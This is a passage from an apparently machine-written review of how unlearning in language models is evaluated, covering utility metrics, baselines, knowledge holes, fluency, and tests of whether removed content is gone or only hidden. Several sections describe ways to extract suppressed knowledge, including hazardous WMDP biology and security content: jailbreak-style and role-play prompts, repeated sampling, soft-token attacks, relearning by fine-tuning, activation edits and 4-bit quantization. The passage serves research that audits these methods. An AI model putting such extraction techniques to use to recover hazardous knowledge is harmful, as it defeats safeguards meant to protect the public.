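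The separate scores are more informative. When Maini and colleagues removed ten authors from Llama 2 7B by gradient ascent with retain training, word overlap fell sharply on the retain set, less on Real Authors and hardly at all on World Facts. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern within a retain set, where answers changed more for examples that were closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations.

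### Choosing the baseline

Fine-tuning can itself damage the model before unlearning begins. Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small OPT models on text from *The Lord of the Rings*. They then ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent with the same two additions as Yao and colleagues: mismatched answers and a KL penalty on BookCorpus.

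After fine-tuning, the model answered ordinary questions in the voice of the novel. When asked what water is, it replied "It is the water of the sea" and attributed the line to Gandalf. It named George W. Bush as president of the USA, but presented the answer as a line spoken by the hobbit Merry. After unlearning, the model answered both questions plainly again. But when prompted with a line from the book, it continued with a string of exclamation marks.

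| Similarity score | Base model | Target model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, prompts from the novel (similarity to the novel) | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary prompts (higher is better) | 0.611 | 0.102 | 0.371 |
| OPT-2.7B, prompts from the novel (similarity to the novel) | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| OPT-2.7B, ordinary prompts (higher is better) | 0.740 | 0.237 | 0.503 |

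Fine-tuning lowered OPT-1.3B's score on ordinary prompts by 0.51. Unlearning then raised it by 0.27, so the unlearned model scored higher than the target model but 0.24 lower than the base model. Arora and colleagues call the effect on ordinary prompts minimal, which fits neither comparison. Because they fine-tuned only on the novel, the base model also shows how a model would behave after perfect removal. By that standard, the unlearned models forgot too much, since their output resembles the novel less than the base models' output does.

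In an experiment with a retain set, the right baseline depends on what is being tested. The base model never learned the retained texts, so only the target and retrained models can serve as references for those. For real authors, world facts and general benchmarks, the evaluator should test the base model as well. The drop in score from the base model to the target model is the damage from fine-tuning, and any further drop is the damage from unlearning.

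### Utility in MUSE

Lee and colleagues measure utility only on questions about the retain set and report losses relative to the retrained model. On Books, task vectors lose 13% and WHP loses 15%. But the target model already scored below the retrained model, so the losses relative to the target model are only 3% and 5%.

The table gives the share of the target model's score that remained after unlearning, calculated from their results.

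| | News: forget questions | News: retain questions | Books: forget questions | Books: retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 52% | 100% | 49% | 111% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 49% | 49% | 0% | 16% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 79% | 81% | 37% | 56% |
| NPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO, retain training | 85% | 73% | 0% | 34% |
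| NPO, KL penalty | 77% | 82% | 42% | 67% |
| Task vectors | 104% | 101% | 88% | 97% |
| WHP, MUSE version | 33% | 51% | 94% | 95% |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO destroyed all utility, and adding a retain term saved part of it. On News, though, the versions with a retain term lost roughly similar shares of their knowledge of the articles to be removed and of other news. They weakened the model's knowledge of news in general more than they removed particular articles. Task vectors kept the most utility, but they removed almost nothing. The paper's text reports a utility loss of 24.2% to 100% for all methods, but its results include several smaller losses and a slight gain for task vectors on News.

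*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later reported better results for RMU on Books. The unlearned model scored 26.9 on questions about the forget set and 53.2 on questions about the retain set, or 45% and 80% of the target model's scores. The paper's retrained model has a utility of 69.1, compared with 74.5 in the original benchmark, so losses measured against it look smaller.

Lee and colleagues also tested four sizes of the News forget set, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest after removing the largest. When they removed the largest set in four successive parts, utility tended to fall further with each request. A company might have to handle requests this way because the General Data Protection Regulation's 30-day deadline prevents it from saving them up indefinitely. *MLUBench* (2026) found a similar build-up of damage in models that process images, even when unlearning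 changed only the language part.

Some of this damage may come from the number of updates rather than the amount of content. One epoch takes about 12 updates on 0.8 million tokens and 50 on 3.3 million. Four consecutive requests also require about four times as many updates as one, if each runs for the same number of epochs. Comparing runs with the same number of updates would separate the two causes.

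### Damage that general benchmarks miss

Most papers measure general ability with existing tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that such tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

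The researchers looked in two ways for questions that the unlearned model answered poorly. To test topics close to the forget set, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from it. To search more widely, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered poorly. A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how many answers received a 1, which usually means an incomplete or nonsensical answer. Before unlearning, at most 1% of answers did.

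| Method | MMLU, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after | Nearby questions rated 1 | Searched-for questions rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO, retain training | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

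The last column covers only questions that the search kept because they had already produced very bad answers, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. For RMU, 98.7% means 74 out of 75 questions. The nearby questions weren't selected this way, so they give a fairer picture of the damage around the forget set. Scores on MT-Bench, where the model writes its answers, also fell clearly for the first three methods, while scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, barely moved. Multiple-choice tests seem to miss much of the damage, since a model can still pick the right option when it can no longer write a good answer.

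Ko and colleagues tried two repairs, but new searches found more failures after each. In one, they took the model unlearned by gradient ascent with mismatch and trained it on the questions it had failed. This fixed nearby questions, but harmful answers came back in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the training loss. In the other, they added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again. This kept the harmful answers away, but in each of three rounds, 87% to 95% of the questions found by a new search got the lowest rating.

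Ling and colleagues found damage that appears only when a harmless question shares a prompt with forgotten material. They used RMU to remove hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Zephyr 7B, and its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%. But when they put a question about the hazardous material before each MMLU question, the RMU model scored 29.5%, close to guessing among four options, while the original model scored 55.9%. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity. RMU replaces the activations for forgotten text with noise, which apparently disrupts how the model processes the rest of the prompt. Their own method, which moves those activations towards ones typical of retained text, reached 42.2%.

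Both studies removed knowledge that models had learned in pretraining, but their tests also suit text added by fine-tuning. An evaluator could put a page of the forgotten novel before an unrelated question and compare the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's. The retrained model's result would show how much the page distracts a model that never learned the book.

### Predicting the damage

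Su and colleagues measured how damage spreads and tried to predict that spread before unlearning. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, and compared perplexity before and after. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse prediction.

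With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.20 on the forgotten passages, 3.80 on others from the same cluster and 2.42 on the remaining clusters. Loss on the remaining clusters rose about half as much as loss on the forgotten passages. In a multiple-choice quiz on the passages, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so by this measure the damage to the remaining clusters looked milder. NPO and UNDIAL did far less harm, but that may be because they removed little, as they raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

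For the prediction, Su and colleagues divide the damage to an evaluation set e by the effect on the forget set f:

ρ = log(PPLₑ after / PPLₑ before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

A ρ of 0 means no damage, and a ρ of 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. They trained regression models to estimate ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as length and variety of vocabulary. The most useful feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the texts' meaning. Greater distance predicted less damage. The best of three types of regression model explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ on a cluster it had not been trained on, depending on the language model and unlearning method.

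These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best predictor was chosen after the test. The paper also gives conflicting rank correlations for UNDIAL, with 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. The predictor also needs training data from about 90 earlier unlearning runs, which is practical for a company with many unlearning requests but not for a single experiment. Someone running a single experiment can still use the distance between texts to decide where to look for damage.

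### Fluency

Knowledge tests can miss a model that no longer writes properly. After two epochs of gradient ascent with a KL penalty, Llama 2 7B began a normal sentence about Raven Marais and ended it with "running running running". *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks fluency by dividing the model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. A ratio near 1 on retained texts is good, while a higher ratio on the forget set is compatible with successful removal.

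Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, so a model can have good perplexity and still get stuck in loops when generating its own text. Yao and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the output, which catches these loops. Dorna and colleagues run a gibberish classifier on the model's answers about the forget set and combine the result with TOFU's model utility. Testing fluency on the forget set matters because a model may write normally about everything else, like the one that produced exclamation marks only for passages of Tolkien.

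### Reading forgetting and utility together

Lee and colleagues plot knowledge of the forget set on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical. On News, the target model is at (63.9, 55.2) and the retrained model at (33.1, 55.0), so a perfect method would move the model straight left. Plain gradient ascent and NPO end at the origin, where both scores are zero. A method on the straight line from the target model to the origin has lost the same share of both kinds of knowledge, and one that stays next to the target model has barely changed either score.

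Maini and colleagues plot utility on the horizontal axis and forget quality on the vertical, so a perfect method moves a model straight up. Both measures are needed because a model that writes gibberish may give true and false answers similar probabilities and so get a high forget quality. Such a model can be recognized by its low utility, which puts it far to the left.

A single combined score loses this information. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean of forgetting and utility to choose which saved version of a model to report. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean, as Dorna and colleagues do. The table applies both means to MUSE News, measuring forgetting as 100 minus the knowledge score. In the last column, forgetting is instead scaled from 0 at the target model's score to 100 at the retrained model's and capped at 100, and utility is a percentage of the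 target model's utility.

| | Plain mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, no unlearning | 46 | 44 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 61 | 60 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| NPO, retain training | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 48 | 48 | 61 |
| Task vectors | 45 | 42 | 0 |
| WHP, MUSE version | 54 | 42 | 68 |

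The plain mean ranks the model that gradient ascent destroyed above most of the others. The harmonic mean corrects this but still ranks the untouched target model above five of the six methods. The target model has full utility, and although it has forgotten nothing, it gets 36 points for forgetting because its answers never matched the reference wording perfectly. Rescaling removes this advantage, but WHP still ranks first, although it lost half of the knowledge it should have kept.

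Even with sensible scaling, methods that fail in very different ways can get the same combined score. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, IdkNLL and NPO both scored 0.15 overall, though IdkNLL forgot almost nothing (0.08), whereas NPO forgot too much and scored poorly on privacy.

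## Testing whether the content is gone or only hidden

An unlearning method can delete content from a model's weights, or leave it there and stop the model from producing it. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these outcomes because they measure only the model's responses to a fixed list of prompts, and models with very different weights can give the same responses. For example, the MUSE version of WHP never changes the target model's weights, yet its recitation score on News is close to the retrained model's.

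To look for hidden content, researchers change the prompts, weights or activations and see whether the content comes back. The change must not supply the content itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that many tests break this rule by putting new information into the model, where it is hard to separate from what the model already had. Applying the same change to the retrained model shows how much the test itself contributes.

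### Eight tests on Who's Harry Potter

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. They had measured removal with a score called Familiarity, in which GPT-4 rates how closely the model's continuations match the Harry Potter books. Unlearning had lowered this score by 77%, to 0.09.

The forgetting partly persisted under further tests. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored below the original Llama 2, although Llama 2 was itself poor in those languages. Telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but less than unlearning had. The unlearned model's score rose modestly with prompts like those used to bypass a chatbot's safety training, and with prompts that began with a summary or the first lines of the first book.

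The results changed more when Lynch and colleagues replaced the Familiarity score. They suspected that it favored this method, since it gives points for the distinctive names that the method trains a model to avoid. On trivia questions with short answers, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original, and on questions with two options it did only a little worse. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right option from a model's activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original.

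The trivia result is the strongest evidence that knowledge remained, because a question gives the model little help. The relearning result is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model came close to the original's Familiarity, but that much text would teach any model the names and places. Lynch and colleagues gave the original Llama 2 the same training, which shows how a model that knows the books responds. They had no model that had never read the books, which the fine-tune-first design provides.

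### The Microsoft study

On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research published *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a post about a study of TOFU. The same eight people wrote the paper that gives the details, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and used each of four methods to remove two of them. A second language model then wrote questions designed to draw out the removed facts and reworded the questions that failed.

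The test used eight kinds of question, including role-play, appeals to authority, imaginary scenarios, multiple choice, sentences to complete and direct questions. With 40 facts and four methods, this gave 1,280 responses. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, rated how much of the correct answer each response revealed on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. The last row of the table is for what the paper calls the unprotected base model, presumably the target model.

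| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Lowest and highest leakage by kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% / 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% / 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% / 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% / 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

By this measure, unlearning achieved almost nothing, although three of the four methods had a forget quality above 0.9. For every method, multiple-choice questions drew out the least content. Some of the content was certainly still in the models, because one response reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and another named the literary prize that an author had won.

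However, the comparison lacks the retrained model's leakage rate, which several details suggest could be high. The paper's main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. The judge also gives high scores to plausible but wrong answers. When a model said that this author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, the judge scored the answer 0.739. Its ratings have a correlation of 0.924 with word overlap. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but on TOFU even models that have never seen the answers get more than a third of the words right.

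A person who checked ten responses without seeing the ratings disagreed with the judge on three. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and had rated a real leak 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked examples are too few to estimate an error rate. Guessable questions probably don't explain all the leaks, because they should leak with every method, yet ratings for the same question correlated only weakly between methods (at most 0.29). However, a noisy judge would also produce weak correlations.

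Direct questions drew out the removed content 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, which for three of the methods is more than the average over all eight kinds of question, so the results don't show that clever prompting is the main problem. The conflict between these leaks and forget quality may come mostly from the measures, because forget quality misses moderate differences when there are only 40 questions. Settling the matter requires the retrained model, which already exists, since it is used to calculate forget quality.

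The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages, without attempting persuasion, and only 33 of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. This test measured leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge, so the two rates are not comparable. None of the 33 leaks were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but if the reference answers were in English, a correct answer in one of these scripts would have shared almost no words with them.

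### Repeated attempts

Asking again after a failure raises the success rate of any model, including one that is guessing. If each attempt has a probability p of giving the right answer, the probability of at least one right answer in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that guesses an author's genre correctly 5% of the time has a 92% chance of naming it at least once in 50 attempts.

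This matters for tests that sample many answers instead of taking only the model's most likely one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Leak@k*, found that sensitive information reliably resurfaces under sampling for almost all existing unlearning methods. Sampling is a realistic test because a user can press "regenerate", but the retrained model must be given the same number of attempts.

Some tests, called soft-token attacks, add artificial tokens to the prompt and adjust their numerical values until the model produces the answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that these attacks are inadequate for auditing. The attack tunes thousands of numbers towards a known answer, so the answer may come from the input rather than from the model.

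### Relearning and its control

A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the content returns. The proper control is the retrained model, fine-tuned on the same data in the same order with the same settings. If the unlearned model needs 10 steps to answer half of the questions and the retrained model needs 40, traces of the first training probably remain. If both need 40, the test has found no evidence of such traces.

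The experimenter can fine-tune on the whole forget set, or fine-tune on half of the facts and test the other half, so that the right answers are never in the relearning data. The second version works only if one half gives no clues to the other. Birthdays are suitable because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, while chapters of a novel are less suitable. Even with birthdays, the score may rise because the model has relearned the form of an answer, and comparison with the retrained model shows how large that effect is.

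Damage from unlearning complicates the comparison. A model that gradient ascent has reduced to repeating one word starts with a word-overlap score near zero, below the retrained model's. A few steps of fine-tuning on any normal text may raise that score by restoring the model's ability to write English, without recovering the novel. Fine-tuning both models on unrelated text of the same kind would measure how much of the gain comes from this effect. Comparing the probability of the true answer with that of similar false ones also helps, since fluency raises both.

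A test may find no hidden content because it was too weak. In one 2025 study with questions about hazardous knowledge, relearning had an effect at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and almost none at 10⁻⁶. This is unsurprising because AdamW limits the size of each update in proportion to the learning rate, so steps at 10⁻⁶ can undo at most about a tenth of the change that the same number of steps at 10⁻⁵ can make. The optimiser used for unlearning also affects how well a model resists relearning.

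The test can also fail by being too strong. After enough training on the full forget set, both models have learned all of it and the difference between them disappears. The experimenter therefore needs to try several learning rates and score both models every few steps.

Researchers can check whether a relearning test is sensitive enough by running it on a model known to contain hidden content. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes training pairs of names and birthdays into one set of a model's layers, then running gradient ascent only on other layers. This left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged, and retraining did recover information. If a relearning test cannot detect the facts in a model like this, its failure to detect them in another model is only weak evidence that they are gone.

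### Looking inside the model

Tests on activations try to find content that the model does not write down. For Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, the starting point is the name of the person or character to be forgotten. Their audit adds random noise to the numbers that represent this name in a question and runs several noisy versions through the model. At layer k, it then computes

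δₖ = Aₖ − (1/n) · Σᵢ Âₖ⁽ⁱ⁾

where Aₖ is the activation for the original question and Âₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ the activation for the i-th of n noisy versions. The difference δₖ isolates what the name contributes. The audit feeds it back into the model while the model writes its answer.

The table gives the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response in the right order. The fourth column is the best result from six audits that change only the prompt.

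| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best prompt-based audit | Activation audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors, gradient ascent | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| TOFU, 10 authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.650 |

On TOFU, the audits had little effect. One score rose from 0.503 to 0.590, but with only 16 questions, that is fewer than two more correct answers. The rise also depended on the settings. Chen and colleagues used layer 12 to get 0.590. At layer 6 the score was 0.394, lower than with no audit, and with four times as much noise at layer 12 it was 0.302. They compared these settings on the same TOFU questions, which favours the audit. A low result could mean that the facts are gone or that the perturbation has disrupted the model.

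The Harry Potter result is more convincing, although simply instructing the model to obey worked better than the activation audit. In one exchange, the unlearned model answered that the books contain no headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster.

A newer study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), looked for the mechanism that hides the answers in publicly available models that had been put through various methods for removing the computer-security knowledge in WMDP. Shone and Dunlap, who both worked at Anthropic, concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), gives the figures. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.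 But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The methods hid the answers in two main ways. In some models, text about computer security set off a disturbance that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, including those treated with gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then fall behind other answers near the end. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed from the activations the single direction in which unlearning had shifted them. The share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction adds no facts about computer security, so this is good evidence that the answers were still in the weights.

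In several models, the researchers also restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some right answers ranked first again. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the restored neurons might contain part of the content. The fine-tune-first design lets researchers check this directly by copying the same neurons from the target model into the retrained model. If the answers do not appear there, the neurons did not contain them.

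### Why hiding comes first

Training may suppress a behaviour long before it changes the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, for example six. They trained small models on the full language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six.

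The models soon stopped writing the other three forms. To test whether the models still represented the meaning of these forms, the researchers replaced a permitted form in the input with an equivalent dropped one and compared the activations. The activations remained almost identical until the models had trained for orders of magnitude more steps.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step. If the gradient keeps pushing the same way, a weight travels about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel out and the weight travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to travel a distance d is therefore

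t ≈ d/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² for random noise

In experiments with three learning rates, the suppression of the dropped forms followed the first formula and the loss of understanding followed the second. When the learning rate is ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the loss of understanding takes a hundred times as many. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the content is hidden but intact.

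Luo and colleagues found the same order in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. If the researchers reintroduced French before then, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much less effective afterwards.

These experiments used no unlearning method. Their fine-tuning only left something out, whereas gradient ascent makes particular texts less likely and may affect the underlying content sooner. A grammar or a language is also different from a fact about one author. Still, the result could explain what Lynch and colleagues saw, and most unlearning runs are short.

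Longer training may not be a good remedy, because it would presumably also erase other knowledge that the training data do not reinforce. The slow change came from noise rather than from training against the dropped forms specifically. In the artificial language, a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values could preserve the dropped forms indefinitely. Unlearning methods that limit damage by keeping the weights close to those of the target model may preserve the forget set in the same way.

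### When recovery is a failure

If the developer claimed only untraining, recovering the facts does not necessarily mean that unlearning failed, because a model retrained without the removed text may know the same facts from the remaining texts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts presumed forgotten may persist through correlated information. A retrained model may be able to infer them in the same way.

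The defence does not cover a model that relearns the text faster than the retrained model. The formal definition of untraining requires unlearning and retraining to have similar probabilities of producing a model in R, for every set R of possible models. R can be the set of models that recite the novel after 20 steps of fine-tuning. If most unlearning runs produce such a model and hardly any retraining runs do, the method has failed at untraining too, regardless of its ordinary scores.

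Another defence is that most users cannot retrain the model. If a company offers a model only through a website, nobody outside can change its weights or activations, and suppression may be enough to stop it from reciting a novel. This is a reasonable answer to a relearning test, but any user can still try rewording or repeated sampling, and the company may bring the content back by accident. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* notes that developers rarely deploy a model in its original form, and storing the weights in 4 bits can restore a substantial part of the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on unrelated data had the same effect. A company that relies on suppression therefore has to test the compressed version it releases, and test again after every later round of training.

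Once the weights are public, the defence no longer applies, because anyone who downloads them can run the relearning test with more data and a higher learning rate than the evaluator used.

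## Whether results carry over to knowledge from pretraining

The main objection to the fine-tune-first design is that injected content may be much easier to remove than content learned in pretraining. In this design, a model learns the forget set in a short final round of training. In practice, a company may have to remove a famous novel or hazardous biology that appeared many times, and in many contexts, in its model's pretraining data.

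Knowledge from fine-tuning is probably easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, for two reasons. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning in reverse, so they may just undo a recent fine-tuning run. Invented facts also have few links to the model's other knowledge, whereas facts about a celebrity are tied to films, places and other people, so removing them may also damage what the model knows about those.

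### Comparisons in models that also process images

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* introduces GEMMU, a benchmark that compares real people with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the 40 synthetic identities and 40 fictitious landmarks, then ran NPO with identical settings on all four groups. On questions with images, the injected knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some barely worked and others destroyed the model.

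The pairs match in subject, but identical settings may not be neutral, as the paper's own learning-rate comparison showed. The curves show how fast the content disappeared, but not how much other knowledge each model had lost by then. The researchers also did both the fine-tuning and the unlearning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Fine-tuning therefore added the knowledge through the same type of update that unlearning used, which may have made it unusually easy to undo.

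The paper adds a mathematical argument about damage. For injected knowledge, going back to the base model removes the content and costs nothing that the base model knew. For pretrained knowledge, let γ be the amount by which the score on the target has to fall, and K the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. If other knowledge suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, the damage to it is at least

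μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ sets the size of the penalty and ε₀ limits how quickly other knowledge could improve instead. With ε₀ = 0, twice as much forgetting means at least four times as much unavoidable damage.

This makes the objection precise but does little to prove it. Going back to the base model does no harm only if the fine-tuning taught nothing worth keeping, and on TOFU it would also erase knowledge of the retained authors. Assuming the penalty is close to assuming that pretrained knowledge is entangled, and the paper itself calls the assumption strong. The derivation also doesn't depend on pretraining, so the same bound would apply to a TOFU target model whose knowledge of the retained authors met the conditions.

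In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) compared the damage from removing injected and pretrained knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They fine-tuned the model on 100 fictional people and then removed 50, and separately removed 20 of 45 celebrities the model already knew well. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten. On a general test of image understanding, the models lost at most about 10% of their original score when fictional people were removed, but over 90% when celebrities were removed.

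The source of the knowledge may not be the only reason for this large difference. Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA only for the experiments on fictional people, so the methods may have changed all the weights when removing knowledge about celebrities. In another of their tests, the choice of which parts of the model to update made a large difference by itself. Gradient ascent lowered the general score by 5% when it updated both the language model and the component that connects it to the images, and by 35% when it updated the language model alone.

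Rankings may not carry over either. MANU, a method that prunes neurons, beat gradient ascent with retain training on an earlier benchmark of fictional people. On GEMMU, which covers real people, landmarks, cars and fruit, gradient ascent with retain training ranked first of nine methods on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while MANU ranked sixth and fifth. The source of the knowledge is only one possible cause of this change, because GEMMU also tunes each method separately and tests on new examples.

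### Comparisons on text alone

The best text-only evidence comes from a relearning test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. The model had learned three of the sets in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. They fine-tuned the model on the fourth, which paired made-up names with random birth years.

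After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts in a set and tested it on another 157 that the retraining facts gave almost no help in guessing. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. The recovery rate for pretrained facts was above 88% with every method. For the injected birth years, it was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods.

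That is close to the lowest rate possible, because the questions are multiple-choice and even a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, the retraining recovered almost nothing. An evaluator who tested only injected facts would have concluded that two of the methods remove information, although both had mostly hidden the pretrained facts.

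Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one injected dataset. A random birth year is also a different kind of fact from the year of a historical event, which a model can connect with many other things. The result could come from the kind of fact as well as from how the model learned it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared unlearning with knowledge editing, which changes the answer a model gives to a particular question. Here they changed it to a statement that the model does not know. They removed 40 real-world facts to test pretrained knowledge and 20 facts from PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts, to test injected knowledge. The table shows word overlap with the right answers, first on the forget set and then on the retain set. A good method scores low on the forget set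 and high on the retain set. DPO trains the model to say "I don't know".

| Method | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Llama 2 7B, injected | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Mistral 7B, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
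| WISE (editing) | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Plain gradient ascent wrecked both models when the target was pretrained knowledge but was fairly selective with injected knowledge. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions meant to preserve other knowledge, showed the opposite pattern. On Llama, it was the best of these five methods at separating facts to remove from facts to keep when the facts came from pretraining, and the worst when they were injected. The broader claim that editing suits pretrained knowledge and ordinary unlearning suits injected knowledge is less certain, since WISE and DPO are exceptions on Mistral. The two tasks also differ in subject and in the number of facts to remove, and more facts can mean more updates for gradient ascent.

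Injected facts were not the easier test for AlphaEdit. Its results still weaken the common argument that easy benchmarks are useful because a method that fails the easy test will also fail the hard one.

### What TRIAGE measures

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* looks for differences inside the model. For a set of texts X, it calculates how sensitive the loss is to each weight wᵢ:

Fᵢ(X) = average over X of (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

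It then compares the complete list of these values, F, before and after unlearning:

ΔCoFi(X) = 100% · ‖F_before(X) − F_after(X)‖ / ‖F_before(X)‖

CoFi, short for "Concept Fisher", is based on Fisher information, a statistical measure of sensitivity. A second measure, CHess, measures sensitivity using second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Both measure changes in how the model processes the texts, but such changes don't necessarily mean that it has lost the content.

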